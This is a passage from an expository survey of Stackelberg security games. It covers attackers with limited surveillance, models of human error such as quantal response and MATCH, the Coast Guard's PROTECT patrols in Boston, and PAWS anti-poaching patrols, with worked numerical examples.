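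In the simultaneous game, the attacker chooses his targets without seeing the defender's plan. He always hits target 1 and uses his other strike on target 2 or 3 with equal probability. A guard at target 1 reduces the defender's loss by 1. A guard at target 2 or 3 reduces it by 3 half the time, an average of 1.5. She therefore leaves target 1 open, splits the guard between the other two, and loses 12.5 on average. An attacker with only one strike has to randomize over all three targets, and he can choose probabilities that make the guard equally useful at each. A second strike lets him attack target 1 every time and still threaten the others.

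Again, one wrong choice is much worse than the other. Using the Stackelberg plan against an attacker who has seen nothing raises the defender's loss from 12.5 to about 12.83, while using the Nash plan against one who has watched raises it from 5 to 12.5. Neither example proves a general rule, but both suggest leaning toward the Stackelberg plan when there is a fair chance that the attacker is watching.

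### Learning from a few sightings

Most attackers presumably fall between these extremes, watching for a while and then acting on what they have seen. *Security Games with Limited Surveillance* (An, Kempe and colleagues, 2012) models such an attacker as a Bayesian who starts with a belief about the defender's mix and revises it after each observation. Each observation shows him one complete roster, such as all the checkpoints on a given day. In the simplest version, he begins as if he had already seen every roster once, then adds each new sighting to the count. With two possible rosters, one sighting of the first leads him to believe that the defender uses it two-thirds of the time. He attacks the target that looks best given his belief.

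More observations can hurt the attacker. In a zero-sum game with one guard and two targets, worth 1 and 0.99, an attacker who has made one observation strikes whichever target he saw open. If the guard is at the first target with probability x, the defender's expected loss is 0.99x² + (1 − x)². Its minimum is 0.497, when x is close to one half, which equals her loss to an attacker who knows x exactly.

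After two observations, the attacker may have seen the guard once at each target. He then thinks the guard is equally likely to be at either one, and he attacks the first target because it is worth slightly more. The defender can plan for this by guarding the first target about 61% of the time, which lowers her expected loss to 0.469. With no observations, he would always attack the first target, and she could always stop him by guarding it.

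These gains depend on the defender knowing the attacker's initial beliefs and how many observations he made. An and colleagues warn that such a finely tuned plan could perform badly if her estimate is slightly off. They tested this on 100 random games with five targets, one guard and payoffs between −100 and 100. When the attacker made ten observations and the defender had planned for one, her payoff was 41.0 lower than with the right estimate. When he made one and she had planned for ten, it was 21.3 lower, so it is safer to overestimate the number of observations. With the Stackelberg strategy, her payoff was 49.3 lower than with the right estimate against one observation and 26.2 lower against ten. Results with payoffs from the airport's dog patrols were similar.

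The simulated attacker learned very slowly, which weakens this result as evidence against the Stackelberg plan. In the standard setting of these experiments, he began as if he had already seen each of the five rosters 11 times. Ten real sightings added to those 55 imaginary ones make up only 15% of the evidence behind his belief. Even if he saw the guard at the same target on all ten days, he would put the chance of finding the guard there at 32%. The advantage over the Stackelberg plan was smaller when the attacker began with a belief close to the equilibrium of the zero-sum version of the game.

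The attacker may also choose how many observations to make, since watching takes time and may get him caught. *Security Games with Surveillance Cost and Optimal Timing of Attack Execution* (An, Brown and colleagues, 2013) models an attacker who decides after each observation whether to strike or keep watching. Each observation subtracts a fixed amount from his payoff but changes his belief less than the one before, so he eventually stops. Suppose the largest difference between his payoffs for an unguarded and a guarded target is 20, each observation subtracts 0.4, and there are five rosters. If he starts as though he had already seen each roster once, he will make at most 45 observations.

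This limit makes the attacker's problem finite, so the defender can work out every sequence of observations that would lead him to attack. In random games, planning against such an attacker gave her a higher payoff than assuming a fixed number of observations, and both gave her more than the Stackelberg plan. She still has to know his cost of observing. An and colleagues found that the advantage held when she overestimated this cost by up to 0.2, but they did not test underestimates, because games with low costs took too long to compute.

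### Human attackers

*Robust solutions to Stackelberg games* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2010) presents COBRA, a method meant for planning against attackers whose reasoning and observations are both limited. COBRA draws on psychological research into how people judge probabilities, particularly on anchoring, in which someone with little information starts by treating every possibility as equally likely and adjusts too little when evidence arrives.

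The two-target game with values 10 and 5 shows how a defender could use this. Against an attacker who knows her mix, she guards the first target two-thirds of the time, and he expects 3.33. If his belief instead lies halfway between even odds and the truth, she can guard the first target five-sixths of the time and he will believe it is two-thirds. The two targets still look equally good to him, and if he attacks the first he gets only 1.67. If she is wrong about him and he knows the true figure, he attacks the second target and gets 4.17. Compared with her original mix, she could gain twice as much as she could lose.

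In the group's laboratory experiments, people played the attacker against several defender strategies after seeing a limited number of the defender's choices. According to Korzhyk and colleagues, the strategy that allowed for anchoring did best. They would like to see such experiments repeated with expert players, because a laboratory volunteer has much less reason to study the defender than somebody planning an attack. An and colleagues object that COBRA's users must tune its parameters by hand. Their Bayesian attacker also shows the anchoring bias if he starts from equal odds, since his belief is a weighted average of those odds and what he has seen. The difference is that the weight on equal odds shrinks as he keeps watching.

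### When the defender can ignore limited surveillance

Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia, in *Lazy Defenders Are Almost Optimal Against Diligent Attackers* (2014), ask how much a defender loses if she ignores all this and plans for an attacker who knows everything. Their attacker makes k observations and believes exactly the frequencies he has seen. The game is zero-sum, with payoffs between −1 and 1. The defender has m guards, each of whom can cover at most d targets at once. The theorem is that her loss, compared with the best plan against exactly k observations, is at most of the order of

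√(ln(mdk) / k).

The number of targets does not appear in the bound.

Part of the reason is that in a zero-sum game the Stackelberg plan caps what the attacker can get from any target, so he can't exceed the cap by misjudging the odds. The defender might still gain more by exploiting his errors. After k observations, though, the attacker has seen guards at no more than mdk different targets, so at least one of the mdk + 1 most valuable targets has been unguarded every time. He will never prefer a less valuable target to that one, so only these mdk + 1 targets matter. With enough observations, his estimates for all of them are probably close to the truth, and the defender can do little better than if he knew her plan.

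The proof guarantees a small loss only after many observations. For m guards who can each cover up to d targets, and an attacker who has made k observations, the loss is at most 2√(ln(mdk + 1)/k) + 2/(mdk + 1). With one guard who covers one target, this bound is 0.88 after 20 observations, 0.45 after 100 and 0.17 after 1,000, where the whole range of payoffs is 2. Even after three months of daily observation, the bound allows a considerable loss. These are worst cases, and typical losses may be much smaller, but Blum and colleagues also construct games in which the loss shrinks only as 1/√k. The loss can stay near one half if the guards can cover a huge number of targets at once. For ten observations, the construction needs guards who can together cover at least 92,378 targets.

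The zero-sum condition is essential. In their counterexample, the attacker gets 1 for striking either of two targets if it is unguarded and 0 if it is guarded. If he strikes the first target, the defender gets 1 if it is guarded and 0 if it is unguarded. If he strikes the second, she gets 0 if it is guarded and −1 if it is unguarded. Both players get 0 at every other target.

Her Stackelberg plan is to split one guard evenly between the two targets and count on the attacker to break the tie by striking the first, which gives her an average payoff of 0.5. But an attacker who makes an odd number of observations never sees a tie. Each target looks less protected half the time, so her average is 0 no matter how long he watches. She does better by guarding the first target slightly less than half the time, so that he can see the difference (the paper's text has "slightly more", evidently a slip).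 If she guards it 45% of the time and he makes 101 observations, he picks it about 84% of the time and she averages about 0.31. As the number of observations grows, she can move closer to an even split, and her average approaches 0.5.

Blum and colleagues consider the condition mild because several deployed systems, including the US Coast Guard's, use zero-sum payoffs. However, the games for the Los Angeles airport and the air marshals are not zero-sum. The random games in which An and colleagues found large gains were not zero-sum either, so the two sets of results do not conflict. The theorem also does not cover an attacker who starts with 55 imaginary sightings, even in a zero-sum game, because he does not believe the frequencies he sees.

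### What one sighting gives away

In all these models the attacker learns about the probabilities but not the roster in use on the day of the attack. Xu, Dughmi and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating the Curse of Correlation in Security Games by Entropy Maximization*, consider an attacker who sees part of that day's roster. Poachers, for instance, are known to watch ranger patrols.

Two schedules with identical coverage probabilities can differ greatly in how much he learns from such a sighting. Suppose there are two guards and four targets of equal value, each covered half the time. The method of laying the probabilities end to end on a line then uses only two rosters, one covering targets 1 and 3 and the other covering targets 2 and 4. An attacker who can see whether target 1 has a guard knows the whole roster and can always find an open target. Targets 2 and 4 are open if target 1 has a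 guard, and target 3 is open if it does not.

Now suppose the defender uses all six possible pairs equally often. The coverage probabilities are the same. If the attacker sees a guard at target 1, each of the other targets is open with probability 2/3. If he sees no guard there, each is open with probability 1/3. An attacker who has to strike one of the others that day succeeds half the time, the same as if he had seen nothing. An attacker who can wait for a day when target 1 has a guard succeeds two-thirds of the time. The defender cannot remove this advantage, because posting a guard at one target leaves one fewer for the others.

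Xu and colleagues give an example with two rangers, four areas and three times of day, in which a mix of three patrol routes achieves the desired coverage. An attacker who looks at only one area in the morning can identify an area that will be empty in the afternoon.

They propose computing the best coverage probabilities as usual, then choosing, from all the mixes of rosters that produce them, the one with the highest entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the draw is. The defender does not need to know which target the attacker can see. A plan built around a particular leak could do better if she guessed the leak correctly, but the attacker could mislead her about where he was watching. Because the method keeps the same coverage probabilities, an agency can add it to an existing scheduler. In some of their experiments, the defender did nearly as well as if nothing had leaked.

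Finding the highest-entropy mix is #P-hard in general, so no fast method is known. Xu and colleagues found fast algorithms for a fixed number of guards and for air marshals on round trips. Marshals need high-entropy schedules more than most guards do, because anyone who recognizes a marshal on an outbound flight can expect him on a return flight. A higher-entropy schedule can only vary which return flight he takes.

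### Ties the defender cannot break

The usual justification for the tie-breaking rule is that a slight change in the defender's mix would make the attacker prefer the option the defender wants. Guo, Gan and colleagues (2019), in *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games*, show that such a change may not exist when there are limits on which guards can cover which targets.

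Round trips give a simple example. Suppose one marshal covers either flights A and B together or flight C, and the attacker gains 10 from an unguarded flight and nothing from a guarded one. The defender loses 1 if he succeeds on A, 20 on B and 5 on C. Flights A and B always have the same coverage, so he is indifferent between them. In the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, the marshal covers each option half the time, and the defender's expected loss is 0.5, assuming the attacker picks A. If he picks B, her expected loss is 10. By covering A and B slightly more than half the time, she can make him strictly prefer C and limit her expected loss to about 2.5.

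Guo and colleagues define a defender's utility guarantee as the payoff she can count on however the attacker breaks ties. They show that the strong Stackelberg equilibrium can have a far worse guarantee than other strategies, and that many published results may therefore be too optimistic. Their alternative, the inducible Stackelberg equilibrium, always exists and has the highest guarantee. Existing methods can compute it because the problem reduces to finding a strong Stackelberg equilibrium.

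## Boston harbor: patrols planned for attackers who make mistakes

In April 2011 the US Coast Guard began scheduling its patrol boats in the port of Boston with a program called PROTECT (Port Resilience Operational/Tactical Enforcement to Combat Terrorism). The University of Southern California group behind ARMOR and IRIS built it with Coast Guard staff and again modeled the problem as a Stackelberg game. The earlier programs assumed that the attacker always strikes the target with the highest expected payoff. PROTECT assumes that he knows the patrol probabilities but sometimes picks a worse target.

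### From a harbor to a list of routes

*PROTECT* (Shieh, An and colleagues, 2012) describes a first version of the model that let a boat travel from any target to almost any other. This version needed travel times for hundreds of pairs of targets, ignored the fact that a crew can watch several targets from one spot, and seemed to micromanage the crews. The designers then grouped nearby targets into patrol areas, nine in the Boston model. A patrol became a route that starts and ends at the base area, moves between neighboring areas and fits within a time limit, with a chosen activity in each area. A longer activity is more likely to catch an attacker but leaves less time for other areas.

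Coverage can therefore be partial. If the defender gains 150 from catching an attacker and loses 50 from a successful attack, and a patrol activity catches the attacker half the time, her expected payoff at that target is 50. Contracted risk analysts estimated each target's value from the economic damage and casualties an attack would cause.

Even nine areas produce a huge number of routes, but many of them differ only in order. Suppose a crew can visit area 1 (the base), then area 2, then area 1 again, with a long or a short activity at each stop. Doing the long activity on the first visit to area 1 protects the port as well as doing it on the second, because only the best activity in each area counts. PROTECT merges such routes into one set of areas and activities. It also drops any set that another set beats, such as short activities in areas 1 and 2 when there is time to make the one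 in area 1 long. It keeps a set that adds a short stop in area 3, because that set protects an area the others do not. With patrols of up to 90 minutes, this cut memory use from 540 to 20 megabytes and running time from 30 seconds to 11. Listing every route was unworkable for longer patrols.

PROTECT computes the best probabilities for the remaining sets and uses them to draw one set. It then picks a random route from all those that match the set, and a random starting time. An attacker who knows which areas a boat will visit still does not know the order.

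### An attacker who usually picks the better target

PROTECT's model of the attacker is quantal response, in which better actions are likelier but not certain. If target i gives him an expected payoff of u_i, he attacks it with probability

q_i = exp(λu_i) / [exp(λu_1) + exp(λu_2) + … + exp(λu_n)],

where n is the number of targets and λ measures how sensitive he is to differences in payoff. A target that pays him one point more than another is exp(λ) times as likely to be his choice.

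In the earlier game, one guard protects three targets worth 10, 6 and 3 to the attacker. Under the plan for a perfect attacker, the guard covers them with probabilities 0.625, 0.375 and 0, so attacking them yields 3.75, 3.75 and 3 on average.

| λ | Chance he attacks the first target | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 19% |
| 4 | 49% | 49% | 2% |
| Very large | 50% | 50% | 0% |

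At λ = 0 every exponential equals 1, so the attacker is equally likely to choose any target. As λ grows, the third target's weight relative to the first, exp(−0.75λ), shrinks toward zero, and his behavior approaches that of a perfect attacker who splits ties evenly instead of breaking them in the defender's favor.

The value of λ depends on the units of the payoffs. Doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling λ, so a value estimated in one game means little in a game with a different payoff scale. For Boston, the designers asked Coast Guard experts, who ruled out both an attacker who picks targets at random and one who never makes mistakes. With Boston's payoffs, an attacker with λ = 4 already concentrates on a single target. The designers considered values from 0.5 to 4 and chose 1.5, because the patrol plan built for it did best on average across that range. The estimate came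 from expert judgment rather than records of past attacks, and Shieh and colleagues list the choice of λ as a problem for future work.

### Why the perfect-attacker plan can waste guards

Suppose the defender in the three-target game would still lose 10 at the first target and 6 at the second, but 20 at the third, perhaps a fuel depot whose importance the attacker does not appreciate. An attacker who makes no mistakes never goes there, so the plan designed for him leaves it unguarded, and the defender expects to lose 3.75.

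An attacker with λ = 1 attacks the third target 19% of the time. Under the same plan, her average loss against him is 6.85, more than half of it from the third target. The plan uses much of the guard's time to make the first two targets exactly equal, which this attacker hardly notices. The best plan against him covers the three targets with probabilities of about 0.54, 0.20 and 0.26, and reduces her loss to 5.11. If he chose at random, she should keep the guard at the third target all the time.

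This plan is harder to compute. The earlier method of solving one linear program per target no longer works, because this attacker might strike any of them. Extra coverage also both makes an attack less likely to succeed and changes how often he attacks.

An example with one dangerous target shows the difficulty. Suppose the attacker would gain 10 there, and the defender would lose 10, if it is unguarded, and he can always get 5 somewhere harmless to her. With λ = 1, her expected loss falls as coverage of the dangerous target rises:

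| Coverage | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 9.93 | 7.62 | 4.39 | 1.08 | 0.09 | 0 |

The first fifth of a guard saves 2.3, the third fifth saves 3.3, and the last saves 0.1. Returns rise and then fall, which makes the problem non-convex. A solver that improves a plan in small steps may stop at one that is better than similar plans but not the best overall. Starting the search from many random points can help. PASAQ, the algorithm in PROTECT, instead approximates the curves with short straight segments, which gives a mixed-integer linear program and a guaranteed limit on the error.

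### Volunteers at the gates

Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues tested this kind of planning on people in *Improving Resource Allocation Strategy against Human Adversaries in Security Games* (2011), and reported further experiments in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games* (2013). In their online game, three guards protect eight gates, modeled on the eight terminals at Los Angeles airport. The player sees each gate's reward, penalty and exact probability of being guarded, then chooses one to attack. The experiment therefore separates mistakes in choosing a target from mistakes in observation caused by limited surveillance.

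The 2013 experiments used seven sets of payoffs, with at least 80 players facing each plan. The researchers had estimated λ at 0.55 from a separate group of 80. Planning for an attacker with that λ gave the defender a significantly higher average payoff than planning for a perfect one in six of the seven cases. It beat the maximin plan, which minimizes the defender's worst possible loss, in all seven. It also beat COBRA, the method that allows for anchoring, in five.

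COBRA lost partly because it protects the defender against any choice close to the attacker's best one and gives little weight to the rest. In one game, the attacker's reward at one gate was 1 and the penalty was 10, and COBRA's strategy guarded that gate no more than 5% of the time. About 10% of players attacked it anyway, and the defender lost 6 each time it was unguarded.

Quantal response predicted individual choices no better than perfect rationality did. Both models predicted that players would attack the gate with the highest expected payoff, and roughly seven in ten attacked a different one. Quantal response was much more accurate about how the choices were distributed over the eight gates, but it did not capture people's preference for the least guarded gate. In two further games where that gate was valuable to the defender, more than 10% of players attacked it under the ordinary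 quantal response plans. Plans from a variant that gave the gate extra weight guarded it better, and nobody attacked it.

### A robust alternative

A planner can also protect against mistakes without predicting them. *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games* (Pita, John and colleagues, 2012) presented MATCH, which assumes the attacker will choose his best target but limits the damage if he doesn't. If he switches to a worse target, the defender's additional loss can be at most β times what the attacker gives up. A very large β removes the limit and gives the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, while β = 0 gives the same worst-case protection as maximin. The experiments used β = 1.

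In the three-target game with the fuel depot, an attacker who switches to the third target under the perfect-attacker plan lowers their own payoff by 0.75 and the defender's by 16.25. MATCH with β = 1 moves half of the guard's time to that target, so switching lowers each side's payoff by 4.18.

| Plan | Coverage of the three targets | Loss to a perfect attacker | Loss to an attacker with λ = 1 | Loss if he strikes her weakest point |
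|---|---|---|---|---|
| For a perfect attacker | 0.625, 0.375, 0 | 3.75 | 6.85 | 20 |
| For λ = 1 | 0.54, 0.20, 0.26 | 4.80 | 5.11 | 14.8 |
| MATCH, β = 1 | 0.43, 0.06, 0.51 | 5.66 | 5.69 | 9.84 |
| Maximin | 0.33, 0, 0.67 | 6.67 | 6.44 | 6.67 |

Each plan is best against the attacker it was built for. MATCH is not the best in any column, but its losses vary much less than those of the first two plans. An experiment would have to determine which kind of attacker real people resemble.

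Pita and colleagues compared MATCH with the quantal response planner in 104 games, more than the ten or fewer in previous studies. In total, 363 people played 8,823 times. MATCH did as well or better in over 90% of the games, although nobody had tuned β.

Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, replied with a better model of the attacker. In subjective utility quantal response, a player scores each target by adding up its coverage, reward and penalty, each with its own weight, and tends to choose targets with higher scores. Unlike an expected payoff, this score gives the penalty the same weight however likely a guard is to be there. The weights fitted to 33 players were −9.85 for coverage, 0.37 for reward and 0.15 for penalty, so ten percentage points more coverage deterred players as much as a 2.7-point cut in the reward.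 The model's predictions were statistically compatible with people's choices in 51 of 100 games, compared with 8 for ordinary quantal response. Adding the defender's payoffs to the score reduced the 51 to 44.

Nguyen and colleagues then ran new contests in which 547 people played 11,102 games. They used 22 sets of payoffs, chosen so that the competing plans differed.

| Players and game | New model significantly better than MATCH | No significant difference | MATCH significantly better |
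|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, 8 targets | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Intelligence experts, 8 targets | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 targets, old weights | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 targets, new weights | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The experts were 27 current or former members of an Israeli military intelligence unit, who stood in for real attackers. They played somewhat better than the online workers, with an estimated λ of 0.91 against 0.77, but were far from perfect. The new planner beat the planner that assumes a perfect attacker in all 22 games against the experts, and 19 of those wins were statistically significant. Its lead over MATCH was smaller with the experts than with the online workers. The lead was also smaller in the larger game until the researchers re-estimated the weights from 388 choices. A model of attackers' mistakes seems to need data from people and games similar to those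 it will be used on.

### What the Coast Guard saw in Boston

The laboratory results only partly apply to Boston, because the designers made the Boston game zero-sum "as a first step". Yang and colleagues did not test a zero-sum game, partly because the perfect-attacker, COBRA and maximin plans are identical in one. In a zero-sum game, an attacker's mistakes can only help a defender who uses the perfect-attacker plan. In the original three-target game, where the third target is worth 3 to both players, that plan loses 3.61 to an attacker with λ = 1, while the best plan against that attacker loses 3.59.

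In simulations with the Boston payoffs, Shieh and colleagues found that the plan for λ = 1.5 gave a higher expected payoff than the perfect-attacker plan when the attackers' λ was anywhere from 0.5 to 4. It also held up better when crews did not carry out the schedule exactly. The perfect-attacker plan leaves several targets tied for the defender's worst expected payoff, so an error is likely to weaken one of them. But the simulated attackers all followed the quantal response formula, so these results show only that the plan tolerates a wrong λ, not that real attackers follow the formula.

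The Coast Guard supplied records of its patrols before and after the change. Under the old schedules, patrols peaked on one day of the week and were scarce on another, and some valuable areas got more visits than less valuable ones on some days and fewer on others. Under PROTECT, the gap between days disappeared and the more valuable areas got more visits throughout the week. The published charts omit the actual numbers for security reasons, and the Coast Guard redrew the patrol areas when it switched to PROTECT.

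The Coast Guard also had a team of mock attackers, who assessed the port as people with ties to al-Qaeda might see it. They judged that the patrols deterred attacks more effectively after PROTECT than before. Crews reported illicit activity, of which there had been no documented reports before, and port businesses remarked that the Coast Guard seemed to be everywhere. The Coast Guard used no additional boats or crews.

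These observations do not separate the program's effect from other changes. The mock attackers also gave crews better guidance on how to patrol, and Shieh and colleagues credit the improvement to both. Crews may have reported more because they were paying closer attention. The Coast Guard did the evaluation itself and gave no figures for deterrence. Most importantly, the evaluation compared PROTECT with schedules made by hand. A plan for a perfect attacker would also have removed the weekly gap, so the records don't show whether modeling attackers' mistakes helped.

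Explaining randomness to users took some work. *PROTECT in the Ports of Boston, New York and Beyond* (Shieh, An and colleagues, 2012) reports that one user saw the same area come up repeatedly and doubted that the schedule was random. That area was worth about ten times as much as the rarely visited ones. The user also noticed that no patrol in a 60-day test had started at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. If 60 starting hours are drawn evenly from 24, each hour has about an 8% chance of never coming up, so about two hours would be missing on average.

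The Coast Guard judged the Boston deployment a success. Tambe, Jiang and colleagues report in *Computational Game Theory for Security* that the Coast Guard later used PROTECT in New York, Los Angeles and Long Beach, and that researchers extended it to ferries such as the Staten Island Ferry.

### Exploiting the defender's model

A defender who plans for mistakes takes a risk, because a better attacker may not make them. In the table of four plans, the plan for λ = 1 leaves the defender 1.74 better off if the attacker makes mistakes as assumed and 1.05 worse off if he is perfect. It is worth using if the chance of facing the mistake-prone attacker is above about 38%. But that chance may fall once attackers learn the plan, because a group that knows she has left a valuable target a little weak, expecting people to overlook it, has good reason to look there.

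The laboratory contests hardly test this. Players made mistakes even though they knew the guard probabilities, which suggests that seeing a plan is not enough to exploit it. But they were playing for small sums, usually a few cents a point, and made each choice quickly and alone. In the 2013 experiments by Yang and colleagues, they did not learn whether an attack had succeeded until the end. Someone planning a real attack on a port could spend months on a single choice and ask others to check it. The closest available evidence comes from the experiments with intelligence experts, and modeling had a smaller advantage over MATCH against them.

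Real attacks don't provide enough data to settle the question either. An and Tambe write in *Stackelberg Security Games (SSG) Basics and Application Overview* that attacks on ports and airports are rare, so defenders there have traditionally not used machine learning to update their strategies. Rangers, by contrast, find new evidence of poaching every month.

The main argument for robust planning, made by Pita and colleagues, is that data on attackers in security settings are sparse and noisy, and that a wrong model can lead to very large losses. MATCH does not need a λ. Another method, monotonic maximin, assumes only that the attacker is more likely to choose a better target than a worse one, and plans for the worst behavior that fits this assumption.

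Such methods still depend on the defender's estimate of what the attacker wants. In the example, MATCH allows a loss of 9.84 at the third target, the fuel depot, because attacking it appears to be a large mistake for him. If he values the depot as highly as she does, attacking it is not a mistake. Of the four plans, only maximin protects her against misjudging his payoffs, because it ignores them, but it does worst against a perfect attacker whose payoffs she has judged correctly.

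Tambe and colleagues describe combining the two approaches as an open research problem. Nguyen and colleagues tried one version, giving MATCH their fitted scoring rule and a value of β chosen to suit it. In the 22 games with online workers, the purely behavioral planner was significantly better than this hybrid in five and worse in three, so adding a limit on losses did the defender little harm even when the model of the attacker was good.

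## Wildlife patrols: learning the attacker over repeated rounds

Rangers in a national park face frequent small attacks, because poachers lay wire snares all year over far more land than a few foot patrols can cover. PAWS (Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security) is a program that plans those patrols. The University of Southern California group behind ARMOR and PROTECT developed it with conservation organizations, again treating the defender as the leader in a Stackelberg game.

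Rangers regularly see evidence of what attackers do, unlike the police at a port or an airport. No single snare is a catastrophe, so a park can try a patrol plan, see what happens and change it. But the evidence is incomplete, because rangers find only the snares near the paths they walk. It also combines the choices of many poachers, who may want different animals.

### From patrol records to random routes

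Fang, Nguyen and colleagues (2017), in *PAWS*, describe a game that rangers replay every few months with new data. The program divides the park into one-kilometer squares and treats each as a target. It uses past sightings to estimate how many animals and how much poaching each square has, including squares with no records. A square with more animals is worth more to a poacher, and the rangers lose what the poacher gains. Because the estimates are rough, PAWS gives each square a range of values, which is narrower where rangers patrol often.

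PAWS predicts where poachers will go using a scoring rule that Nguyen and colleagues fitted to the choices of laboratory players. The rule weighs each target's coverage, reward and penalty. PAWS then searches for coverage probabilities that keep the rangers' result close to the best they could have achieved, whatever the true rewards and penalties are within the ranges considered.

A route has to start and end at the base camp and stay within the equivalent of 10 km of flat walking a day, so many sets of coverage probabilities are impossible. Suppose there are four squares, the camp is in the first, and each of three possible routes covers the first square and one other. Coverage of 0.8, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5 is impossible because every visit to another square also covers the first, which would need coverage of at least 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.2. When no mix of routes can produce the probabilities,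 PAWS adds the constraint they violate and computes again. It ends with a list of routes and their probabilities, in which an average of about 12 routes have a probability above 0.001. A human planner uses the list to schedule the patrols.

Early versions ignored the terrain. In a three-day trial in Uganda's Queen Elizabeth National Park in 2014, one suggested route went straight across water, and the rangers walked around it. Later versions follow ridges and streams, which are easier to walk along and which animals and poachers also use.

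Planners can also reserve some probability for routes through land that rangers have not patrolled. Familiar routes take less effort, but poachers would notice if rangers never left them.

### What the field tests measured

PAWS patrols became regular in a Malaysian forest after a first trial in November 2014. Fang and colleagues compared them with earlier patrols that had surveyed tigers in the same area.

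| | All PAWS patrols | PAWS patrols on new ground | Earlier tiger survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance walked (km) | 130.11 | 20.1 | 624.75 |
| Signs of human activity per km | 0.86 | 1.09 | 0.57 |
| Signs of animals per km | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.18 |

Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fair, because the earlier patrols had a different purpose. The figure for new ground is also based on only about 22 signs of human activity. The results suggest that PAWS sent rangers to busier places, but they are not evidence that random routes deter poachers, a benefit that Fang and colleagues expected only in the long term.

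In later tests in Africa, researchers checked only whether a model trained on patrol records could predict where rangers would find snares. Queen Elizabeth National Park had 14 years of records with more than 125,000 observations, according to National Geographic (2016). In the overview *AI for Social Impact* (2020), PAWS researchers describe a month-long test in which rangers went to two areas that the model rated as hotspots but that patrols seldom visited. Such a test can show that a model finds poaching in seldom-patrolled areas, but not that it can tell areas with poaching from safe ones.

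Gholami, Ford and colleagues (2017) therefore included areas with low predicted risk in the field test they describe in *Taking it for a Test Drive*. Rangers walked about 452 km through 27 areas of the park over five months (the later overview gives eight months). They found more snares and snared animals in the areas with higher predicted risk, Gholami and colleagues report.

*Stay Ahead of Poachers* (2019) describes similar tests that Lily Xu and her colleagues ran in Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda and Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia. They grouped areas by predicted risk and did not tell the rangers which group an area belonged to. This matters because rangers who expect snares may search harder. The researchers concluded that the model's predictive power extended to both parks. They also calculated that patrols that allow for uncertainty in the predictions would detect 30%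 more snares on average, but they did not measure this increase in the field.

These tests support the model's ability to rank areas by how many snares rangers will find there, but none of them compared randomized routes with a fixed schedule. Some of the benefit may not need game theory. In a separate trial in Queen Elizabeth National Park, ecologists used ranger data to reallocate patrols without PAWS, and the University of York's *Poaching patrol* (2016) reports that rangers became more effective at detecting threats.

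### Snares that nobody looked for

The records behind these predictions are biased toward places that rangers already visit. Mongabay's *Where to patrol next* (2020) describes how PAWS learns from patrol data that rangers log in SMART, a free monitoring program. Although a recorded snare was certainly there, an entry without one may mean only that nobody searched for long.

Suppose two valleys have 20 snares each, and rangers find 60% of those in the eastern valley but only 15% in the western one, where they spend less time. They record 12 snares in the east and 3 in the west. If they treat these counts as the true distribution of snares, they will patrol the east even more. Suppose poachers then react by moving, so that the east has 10 snares and the west has 30. At the same detection rates, rangers record 6 and 4.5 on average, so the east still appears to have more snares.

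Dividing each count by its detection rate gives the correct numbers, 10 and 30. But the detection rate is an estimate, and a valley with no patrols has no count to correct. Xu and her colleagues address part of the problem by training some of their models on data that exclude empty entries from places where rangers walked very little. They also estimate how uncertain each prediction is. The only real remedy for places with no records is to send rangers there, which is another reason for the exploratory routes.

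Finding snares is also a different goal from preventing them. In newer versions of PAWS, the model predicts the chance that a given amount of patrolling will find a snare, and the route planner uses that prediction. A plan that maximizes this chance favors places where poachers keep returning over places that patrols have already made safe.

### Regret, and why the past cannot simply be replayed

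PAWS needs a model of how poachers choose targets. In *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009) asked how well a defender can do without one. The defender, a company, starts with no information about its weak points and gradually moves its security budget toward the ones attackers have used. Over many rounds, the attacker's average profit approaches what he would make against the best fixed defense designed with advance knowledge of the whole system.

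The result assumes that the company survives each attack and can move its budget freely. Barth and colleagues say the approach is ill-suited to catastrophic attacks, because the defender has no next round in which to use what it learned. This rules it out for an airline guarding against hijackers, though a park can still use it.

Regret, the standard measure of such learning, is the total payoff of the best single mixed strategy, chosen with knowledge of which attackers were coming, minus the learner's total payoff. A method is called no-regret if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that its average regret per round falls toward zero.

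The airport example with one guard and two types of attacker also fits a park with one patrol and two areas, a river and some hills. Elephant poachers value the river at 10 and the hills at 5, and antelope poachers value them the other way around. The rangers lose 1 whenever poachers strike an area with no patrol. If p is the chance that the patrol is at the river, then, as in the airport example, elephant poachers go to the river as long as p is at most 2/3, and antelope poachers as long as p is at most 1/3.

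Over 100 rounds, 70 with elephant poachers and 30 with antelope poachers, the best fixed choice is p = 2/3. The elephant poachers then strike the river and succeed a third of the time, while the antelope poachers strike the hills and succeed two-thirds of the time. The total loss is about 43.3. Rangers who lost 50 over the same rounds have a regret of about 6.7, or 0.067 per round.

The best fixed strategy must be judged against the same attackers, who are free to choose different targets in response. Although 70 strikes were on the river, a permanent patrol there (p = 1) would have sent every poacher to the hills, where they would all have succeeded.

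### Choosing among a finite list of mixes

*Commitment Without Regrets* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2015) gives a no-regret method for this problem. In each round the defender commits to a mix, and an attacker from a known list of types sees it and responds optimally. An adversary picks the order in which the types arrive, and the defender knows nothing about that order.

Ordinary learning methods compare a finite number of options, but here p can take infinitely many values. A tiny change in p can also send a poacher to a different target, which makes the loss jump. Balcan and colleagues handle this by dividing the possible mixes into regions within which no attacker type changes its target. In the example, the borders are at 1/3 and 2/3. Within each region the loss is linear in p, so it is lowest at one end, and the defender needs to consider only the ends of the regions.

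| Chance that the patrol is at the river | Elephant poachers strike | Antelope poachers strike | Loss to elephant poachers | Loss to antelope poachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | River | River | 1 | 1 |
| 1/3 | River | River | 0.67 | 0.67 |
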